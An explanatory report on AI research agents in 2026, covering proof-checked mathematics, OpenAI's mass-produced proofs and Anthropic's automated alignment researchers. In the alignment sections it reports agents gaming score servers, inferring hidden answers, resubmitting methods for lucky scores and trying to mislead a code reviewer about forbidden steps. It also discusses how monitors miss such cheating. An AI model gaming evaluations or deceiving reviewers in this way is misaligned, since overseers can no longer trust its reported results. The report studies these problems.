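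*BixBench3* (2026) tests agents on whole studies. A scientist chooses the question and the broad methods, and the agent does all the analysis from the raw data. The best of 13 models, GPT 5.6 Sol, scored 0.48, and the worst scored 0.00. Average scores fell from 0.36 to 0.10 when the raw data exceeded 100 gigabytes, and from 0.36 to 0.24 when an analysis took three or more steps instead of one or two. Edison lists the benchmark as its own on its *Benchmarks* page. The results are compatible with Kosmos's 85.5% accuracy on data analysis, because Kosmos worked on at most about five gigabytes of data, which people had usually cleaned first.

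## Mathematics: autonomous discovery with a proof checker

To find an error in a Kosmos report, somebody has to redo an analysis or reread a paper. In mathematics, a program can check a proof written in a language it can read. With this advantage, AI systems in mathematics have built the strongest record of any research agents. They solved dozens of well-known problems in 2026, some with almost no human help.

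### How a proof checker works

A proof starts from accepted assumptions and reaches its conclusion in steps, each of which follows from earlier ones. Published proofs skip many steps and rely on earlier papers, and no mathematician can personally verify everything they use. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck".

Lean, a programming language that dates from 2013, lets authors write definitions, statements and proofs as code. Here is a complete theorem:

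`theorem double (n : ℕ) : n + n = 2 * n := by omega`

The part before `:=` is the statement that n + n equals 2n for every natural number n. The part after it is the proof, which here tells Lean to run `omega`, a program that handles simple arithmetic. Lean turns the output into a chain of elementary steps and passes the chain to a small program called the *kernel*, which accepts the proof only if every step obeys the rules of logic. You therefore don't need to trust `omega`, or the student, professor or AI model that wrote the proof.

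You do need to trust the kernel, because a bad enough bug in it would let through a proof of something false. AI models became very good at finding kernel bugs during 2026, and some people feared that agents would exploit them instead of proving theorems, a form of score gaming (raising a score without achieving what it is meant to measure). In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an agent try this unless somebody had asked it to.

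The main protection against a kernel bug is to run the same proof through several kernels written by different programmers, because those kernels are unlikely to share the bug. Robin's ten analyses of the same data offer less protection against error, because they all use the same language model. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four extra kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche's method never accepts a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory contains none.

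### What a proof checker leaves open

The kernel establishes that a proof proves the statement in the code, which may not be the statement the author had in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example much like this attempt to state it:

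`∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n`

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is greater than 2, then xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The author should have required x and y to be positive.

That slip is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. Typing `n < 0` instead of `n > 2` would be worse. No natural number is below zero, so the statement would be true without making a claim about any number, and the kernel would accept a very short proof.

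A mathematician who knows Lean would notice either mistake in a line this short. Longer statements are harder to check. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, mostly definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. The safest statements use only definitions from Mathlib, a shared library that experts review. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support translating mathematics into Lean on a large scale but warn that a hasty effort would probably do lasting damage.

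The kernel also does not check whether a theorem matters. It accepts a proof of n + n = 2n in the same way as a proof that solves a century-old problem.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Almost every result came from one agent working from one prompt (Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*).

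*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. It estimates very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved about 235 of the 4,000 problems, or 6%. That rate would be far too low for a laboratory that can test only five drugs, but it is excellent for famous open problems if a program can reject the failures.

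OpenAI deserves credit for giving the total, since developers of research agents often publish only their successes. But the total counts problems, so it doesn't show how often the model produced a convincing proof that was wrong.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. By Xena's count, 290 theorems have code, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything in the papers. As of 12 November, nobody had systematically compared the other formal statements with the papers, though Xena's author had no reason to expect problems.

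That leaves about 400 manuscripts without any code. OpenAI warned that some of these results "could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three papers on 7 October. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. None had Lean code. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

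Three withdrawals out of 400, just under 1%, is only a lower bound on the error rate, because few people can referee a long proof in a specialized field and nobody can referee hundreds in a few days. The papers with code are also a poor guide to the rest. Xena's author suspects that OpenAI ran out of time to formalise the others, but formalisation can also stall because a proof is wrong.

Errors can also spread between papers, as the sign error did. One 62-page paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof uses new results from two other papers in the same release. If each of the three papers had a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three were right would be 0.97³, or about 91%.

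None of this uses the model's own confidence. Readers can tell which results have Lean code, which is a useful signal, but it doesn't distinguish a nearly certain proof from one the model barely managed to finish.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

A month earlier, OpenAI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, they are:

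∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure (divided by the density), ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. The term (u·∇)u describes how the flow carries itself along, which can concentrate motion in a small region. The term ν∇²u is internal friction, which evens out differences in speed.

A much simpler equation shows how a solution can become infinite in a finite time. Suppose a quantity u starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, so du/dt = u². The solution is u = 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 at t = 0.5 and 10 at t = 0.9, and it becomes infinite at t = 1. Mathematicians call this a *blow-up* or *singularity*. For about 90 years, they didn't know whether friction always prevents one in a three-dimensional fluid.

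The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any of four statements about the Navier-Stokes equations. Statements A and B say that a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, either in infinite space or in a pattern that repeats like tiles. Statements C and D say that the flow can break down in those two settings, and they allow a smooth outside force. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI's system proved C and D. In its proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force drives it to a singularity in finite time. The result means the equations can stop giving a usable answer, not that real water can reach infinite speed.

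Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents. In OpenAI's account, which Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the launch, having sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI's executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

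Lean checked every step from its basic rules to the formal statement of the theorem, and anyone can download the code and repeat the check. People have to compare that statement with the official problem and confirm, for instance, that the force is smooth, because a force that could itself become infinite would make a blow-up easy to produce.

The check also doesn't cover fluids without an outside force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November, with heavy use of AI, that these fluids can blow up too.

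A proof checker also does not show where an idea came from. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes how Buckmaster and Alpöge were working on the problem before September, following an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The proof is correct regardless of the resulting dispute over credit, but according to Axios, the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools to work on unpublished discoveries.

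### A third of the most-discussed problems

A company can choose which of its results to publicise, so a list of problems that it didn't choose is a better test. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100 problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before the count in early December 2026. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

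Of the top 300 problems, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 95 in 2026. People working alone solved seven of these, and AI systems or people working with them solved the other 88, according to a passage quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026). The 88 include close collaborations as well as answers to a single prompt, so not all of them count as the work of autonomous agents.

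Binder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI therefore did not succeed mostly by searching for counterexamples, even though a single one is enough to disprove a general claim.

### Checked before anyone understood it

The most famous of the 32 is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function and has deep consequences for prime numbers. The function's "nontrivial" zeros lie in the strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that they all lie on the line where the real part is 1/2.

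OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. This implies that the number of primes below x differs from the standard prediction by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, this bound is about 10²¹. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce the exponent to 1/2 and the bound to about 10¹².

Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November, after many rounds of work with Claude that relied heavily on his own expertise. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Claude's attempts at a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge didn't publish one. Reading that many pages full-time, at ten pages an hour, would take about 12 years.

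Within about a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. They had answered four questions:

| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what it should? | It comes from Mathlib, and experts had already vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's version |
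| Is the proof valid? | Several kernels accepted it, including some by third parties |

An author could also cheat by adding an extra assumption. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled this out by confirming that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent kernels checked the whole proof in just 28 minutes.

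The hypothesis is proved, but nobody can yet explain why it is true. Alpöge wrote that he was releasing the argument before mastering the mathematics around it, and he expects others to simplify it greatly. Mathematicians want explanations partly because they can use the ideas elsewhere. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that people who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's 372 results could do many new things with them. The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*.

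If an AI system finds a faster way to work out the cheapest set of cables that joins a hundred towns, and Lean accepts the proof, a programmer can use the method straight away. Someone who wants to adapt it to cables of limited capacity first has to find out which steps of the proof depend on the original problem, which may be unclear in a long machine-written proof. Simplifying the proof and explaining its main idea would help anyone who builds on it later. Aaronson wants people to keep doing this kind of work, though he notes that they could also leave it to AI models.

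## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Alignment research has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, because no program can certify that a model is honest. But researchers can compute a score for some alignment problems. In 2026 Anthropic ran two experiments to see how far agents could raise such scores, one in April on a single problem and one in August on ten. It calls the agents *automated alignment researchers*, or AARs. Each is a Claude model with tools for running experiments and training other models.

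### Weak teachers and strong students

People train today's models partly by judging their answers, which will become harder if those answers come to depend on knowledge the judges lack. *Weak-to-strong supervision* is a small-scale version of this problem. A weak model takes the place of the people and labels the training examples, with some mistakes. Researchers then look for ways to train a stronger model on those labels so that it performs better than the weak one.

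They measure success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 65% has a PGR of (65 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.25. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, points out that a student gets a PGR of 0 if it imitates its teacher perfectly, flaws included.

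*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is the full report of the April experiment. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and the student had four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

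The agents worked 800 hours in total, which is more than those dates suggest. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112. The agents also started with the researchers' code for the published methods and were free to invent new ones. But an agent cost only $22 an hour, and cheap extra hours are much of the reason for using agents.

Each agent had its own workspace, where it proposed ideas, trained models and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The agents shared findings and code. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that giving each agent a different starting direction, even a vague one, helped a great deal. Without this, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though they still reached almost three times the human PGR. Prescribing a workflow hurt performance, because agents left to themselves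 tested an idea on a small scale before running a full test.

### A method the agents found

One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the teacher is reliable. Before any training, it prompts the strong model to pick the better of the two replies, using several wordings and both reply orders. This gives a first guess and shows how stable that guess is. The method then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, such as those where the teacher has low confidence or the two models disagree.

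Bayes' rule combines the guess with the teacher's label. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 30% chance of being better, but the teacher picks A. On examples like this, the teacher picks A 90% of the time when A is better and 10% of the time when B is. The chance that A is better is then:

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%

If the teacher's choices on such examples were no better than coin flips, the chance would stay at 30%. The strong model trains on these probabilities instead of the teacher's raw labels. Its improved predictions then give a better estimate of the teacher's mistakes, and the method repeats the cycle.

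These are standard statistical ideas, combined for a particular problem. Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' methods simple and intuitive, and spent far less time understanding and checking them than inventing them would have taken. They had expected several of the successful directions to fail.

### Results on other tasks

Wen and colleagues tried two methods that the agents had developed for the chat task on two new tasks: checking maths solutions and checking code for correctness. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which are much weaker for code.

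The researchers also tried the method that uses Bayes' rule on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They think the model's first guesses on this data were too weak to correct the teacher's labels, and they suspect this was because they asked for each guess as a one-word choice between A and B.

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed in production, and Anthropic's summary also calls the method tested there the "most effective". But according to the full report, that method had a PGR of 0.78, so we don't know how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would have done in production. A single trial of one method is little evidence either way. Still, Wen and colleagues agree that their agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data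 they work with.

### How the agents gamed the score

In April the agents never saw the test answers, but they could ask the server for a score as often as they liked, and each score revealed a little about the answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test had in effect become a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods.

Some agents exploited this by retraining a model with many random starting points and keeping the version that happened to score best, and some used the scores to work out a few of the hidden answers. On the maths and code tasks, agents also found shortcuts to the right answer that bypassed the weak teacher, which defeated the purpose of the exercise. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of scores helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at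 around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries. But as with the AI Scientist's selective reporting, the best of many noisy scores is usually too high even when every score is genuine. The results on maths and code are therefore better evidence for the best method than its score of 0.97, although the retuning may have inflated them slightly too.

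### Ten alignment failures

In August the agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, had the more practical job of retraining small open models to misbehave less. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes ten separate runs, one for each kind of misbehaviour. In each run, a team of five agents had up to 48 hours to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks. Each method the agents proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

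A method's score on each benchmark is the share it closes of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. This is the PGR formula with the original model in place of the teacher and a perfect score as the ceiling. The agents tried to raise the *geometric mean* of these shares. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 47%, but the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 34%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't do well by fixing only the easiest benchmark.

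| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it has shown it knows to be false, when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
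| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

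The rules barred the agents from training a model on answers written by Claude or any other stronger model. Most methods used the small model's own answers instead. The best method for deception first collected the model's answers to plain factual questions. It then trained the model on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model learned to accept the true statements and correct the false ones, whereas training on false statements alone might have taught it to contradict every statement.

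The agents mostly refined published techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were versions of a single idea, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

### Tests the agents couldn't see

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the original model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers then picked the leading method with the best score on that benchmark and tried it on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the gains persisted.

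A side experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests some caution about the hidden benchmarks. They had a team work on prompt injection with only one benchmark to improve. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% on a second and −12% on a third, so it clearly hadn't fixed the general problem. Yet it closed 69% of the gap on the benchmark that served as the hidden test in the main experiment. At least for prompt injection, a method can do well on the hidden test without being a general fix. Single-benchmark runs on jailbreaks also produced methods that did little on other benchmarks, which is a good argument for giving the agents several at once.

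The researchers also used Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. In each audit, one model invents a situation that might tempt the target model to misbehave and talks to the target over several turns. A judge model then rates the target's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. Nobody used the audits to choose the methods in the ten main runs, so the audits are the cleanest test. The retrained models did better than the originals on almost every failure, at every conversation length.

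For two failures, the researchers also audited methods from different places on the leaderboard:

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| *Original model* | *7.5* | *8.7* |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the winner closed 86% of the distance to a perfect audit score, slightly more than on the benchmarks. On deception, it closed only 28%, compared with 82% on the benchmarks, and did no better than a method from the middle of the leaderboard. The agents' later work on deception may have improved benchmark scores without making the model more honest. Chen and colleagues offer other explanations, for example that the small models were already about as safe as they could get. Four methods per failure are too few to tell which explanation is right.

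The study's own team ran all of these checks. They are much better than the April checks because the agents couldn't see them, but they aren't outside checks like those for CASP or the hurricane forecasts. Anthropic has published the code for both experiments, so others can run their own checks.

### What the retrained models lost

The agents' methods had to pass three tests of general ability, on knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, because a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. A method failed if its 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the original model's.

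The tests had only 200 or 300 questions each, so a method could lose roughly 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass. All ten reported methods lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The results aren't fully independent, because every model answered the same questions, but some of the loss is very probably real. Anthropic's summary of the August study still says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", while the revised paper says, more accurately, that they "largely" preserved them.

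In a longer experiment, 12 agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their highest-scoring attempt reached 48 out of 100 on a combined safety score, but the researchers rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected attempts, 69 had this fault. The researchers had added the refusal check in advance because they knew that refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safe. The best attempt that passed every check scored 21.6, less than half the score of the rejected one.

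### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose training methods for seven of the failures. The participants had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas. The team then implemented the ideas and scored them by the same rules as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

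The people had to submit a complete method without running it or seeing a score, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from each result. For this reason, Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. Anthropic's summary nonetheless features a chart in which agents close 85% of the gap on deception and people close 20%. The chart averages only the best method from each of several agent runs but includes all six human ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea by only about 20% in relative terms.

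That human idea was also very similar to the agents' winning idea. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question. A fairer contest would let people revise their ideas after seeing scores and give them the same budget for experiments as the agents.

In another, better-designed test of human guidance, the team started 30 new runs from the human ideas and 30 from directions the agents chose themselves. The two sets did about equally well, so current agents may not need a person to choose the first idea on problems like these. But both sets of agents had read the same published research, and people had chosen the failures, benchmarks and rules, so the result doesn't mean that agents could do without human ideas altogether.

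### Claude Sonnet 5 retrains Claude Opus 4.8

If agents do alignment research on future models, they will sometimes have to work on models more capable than themselves. Chen and colleagues tried a mild version of this. They had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 work on a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through only a little of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could create training data but not change the training method.

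In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 datasets. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on audits covering ten failures. The released Claude Opus 4.8, after its full alignment training, closed 72%.

This is the closest either experiment came to real alignment work on a leading model, and the result is impressive for so little data. But the agent was trying to raise the audit score directly, so the 65% doesn't come from a hidden test. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the comparison is lopsided because the full training has to cover much more than ten measured failures. Nobody has tested whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

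### Writing methods down before the results

Between April and August, Anthropic changed how it supervised the agents. In August, before training began, an agent had to write a short paper on each method, covering how it worked, the data and the reasons to expect an improvement. The system then locked the text and later published it beside the score.

Scientists call this practice *preregistration*. Someone who sees the results first can easily find an explanation that fits them. If a method meant to reduce flattery happens to improve a privacy score, its author might decide that privacy was the aim. Writing the paper beforehand rules this out. The leaderboard also kept the scores of failed methods, so readers can see that a winner was the best of 150. This partly meets the request Luo and colleagues made after finding that research agents reported their experiments selectively.

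A copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code before each run and rejected methods that used benchmark data or a stronger model's answers. Another check compared the code with the paper. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, and the operating system blocked their access to the hidden benchmark. They could still try repeatedly to raise their scores on the visible benchmarks, as in April, but a separate test now checked whether the gains were real.

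The agents still cheated sometimes. After the runs, Claude models read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 (2.4%), which Chen and colleagues excluded. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a better score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent imitated a benchmark's format in the training data, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some cases fall into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

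The 2.4% counts only the cheating that Claude detected. If the monitor catches half of all cheating, the true figure is about 5%. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and made the final decision on suspicious records, so it may fail to recognise a trick for the same reason that it found the trick acceptable earlier. It reviewed only the records that a first scan had flagged, so it could correct false alarms but couldn't find cheating that the scan had missed.

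Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its reasoning. The company warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

People could check the monitor by reading a random sample of the 1,562 records it did not flag. If they read 100 and found no cheating, the rate of cheating among all 1,562 would probably be below 3%, or about 47 cases. They could also plant known examples of cheating and count how many the monitor finds.

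### Criticism and replies

Anthropic wrote in April that the result was "certainly not a sign" that leading models had become general-purpose alignment scientists. It had picked a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute mainly argue that agents will make errors nobody notices on tasks that people can't judge reliably. They cite the April experiment as an example of an early stage, in which people invent the measure and agents only try to raise the score. They expect that agents will later invent the measures too. A flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that relies on it, and people would find it harder to spot than a flaw in a measure of their own.

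The August study partly addresses this by covering only failures that people already know how to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, its first version, described the work as comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The revised version drops that phrase, which is sensible because people choose the benchmarks and language models grade many of the answers. The new title also omits "reliably". Chen and colleagues concede that agents have nothing to improve when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark.

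Jan Leike, who co-wrote the April study, is more hopeful about how much of the field agents can cover. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that researchers can already measure progress in many areas, using PGR, automated audits and automated attacks on safety systems. In other areas, he suggests that researchers could write a scoring guide, let agents optimise against it, and revise it until it is hard to game. The April researchers went through a few rounds of this, and each time the agents found a new trick. The researchers could recognise the tricks because the task had right answers to compare with. For a vaguer problem, somebody would have to be able to tell whether a result is good or merely scores well.

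## Models that predict the results of experiments

Anthropic's agents could try so many training methods because each attempt was quick and cheap. Experiments on large models cost far more, so it would help to know in advance which ideas are worth trying. Several groups have built models that predict, from descriptions of two methods, which will do better, without running either. These models are the closest thing in AI research to a predictive tool like AlphaFold.

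### BrainBench

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced *BrainBench*, an early test of whether models can predict experimental results. The test pairs real abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with copies altered to report a different result, such as an increase instead of a decrease. Language models picked the real abstract more often than neuroscientists did, and the models were right more often when they were more confident.

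The researchers measured how well a model predicted the wording of each version, based on the text it had learned from, and counted the better-predicted version as its answer, with no explanation required. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench, so success on the test doesn't require reading a paper in anything like the way a person does.

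In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) consider BrainBench too easy because even a small model can score above 80% after some extra training. BrainBench also shows the true result beside a false one, a comparison that a scientist planning an experiment never gets to make.

### Which of two methods works better

Wen and colleagues built a harder test from papers at AI conferences. Each question gives a research goal and two methods, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and asks which does better on a set of benchmarks. The correct answer is the method that did better on most of them. Both methods come from the same paper, so the same researchers had compared them. A language model extracted the methods and results from the papers and summarised each method without its results. Wen and colleagues dropped ties and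 pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

They then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs labelled with the winner and added a program that finds and summarises related papers. They tested this system on 1,585 other pairs, which students had checked against the original papers.

The system got 77% right, compared with 51% to 52% for GPT-4.1 without the training. Wen and colleagues say that untrained models do no better than random guessing, but their scoring makes this hard to judge. They asked each question twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and counted an answer as right only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25% if each answer were a separate coin flip, but 50% if the guesser picked a method at random and stuck with it both times.

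*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), a later study, suggests that models do have some skill without special training. It used the same scoring on a different set of pairs. GPT-5, which had no such training, scored 61%. When its two answers agreed, they were right 69% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 of the harder pairs:

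| Predictor | Pairs right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 of 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 of 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 29 of 45 | 64.4% |

The system got seven more pairs right than the majority vote, which could be luck. The experts seem to have been close to guessing. Each expert agreed with the majority on their topic 75% of the time, but five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, far less than a researcher would spend before committing to a project.

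### Leakage and superficial cues

A model could do well on this test by remembering the results. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues made sure at least one method in every test pair came out after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and they limited the search program to earlier papers.

A model could also rely on cues such as length. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing methods made little difference. The researchers also had a language model suggest other cues, such as a preference for specialised methods, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system got 81% right when a cue pointed to the winner and 69% when it pointed to the loser. So the cues have some influence but can't explain most of the system's success.

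The strictest test used ideas that nobody had published. In an earlier study, researchers carried out 35 ideas, about half of them from an AI system, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the existing method it was meant to beat, and 33 pairs had a clear winner. Their prediction system picked the winner in 21 of them, or 63.6%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because coin flips would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

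### How many experiments a predictor saves

Suppose a group has 20 ideas for improving a training method, and four of them would work. A predictor compares each idea with the current method, and the group tests only the ideas that the predictor rates as better. If the predictor is right 77% of the time for both good and bad ideas, it will keep 4 × 0.77 = 3.1 good ideas and 16 × 0.23 = 3.7 bad ones, so the group will run about seven experiments instead of 20.

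| Accuracy | Experiments run | Experiments saved | Good ideas lost | Experiments per good idea found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No predictor* | *20* | *0* | *0* | *5.0* |
| 50% (coin flips) | 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 64% | 8.3 | 11.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 77% | 6.8 | 13.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

At 103 hours per idea, the 77% predictor would save about 1,370 hours of work and lose roughly one good idea. A group that can't accept that loss could use the predictions only to decide which experiments to run first. It would then find most of the good ideas early and could still test the remaining ideas later.

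A predictor can be accurate without being useful. One that rejected all 20 ideas would be right 80% of the time but find none of the good ones. This is a reason for caution about the result on the 33 unpublished pairs, because Wen and colleagues don't report how often the new idea beat the existing method.

### Ideas from AI systems

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested much newer models on ideas that came entirely from AI. The researchers asked three models to propose changes to programs for eight small machine-learning tasks. In half the cases they asked for changes that would raise the score, and in the other half for plausible changes that would lower it. They ran the 288 proposed changes, and five models then predicted each new score from the idea and the code.

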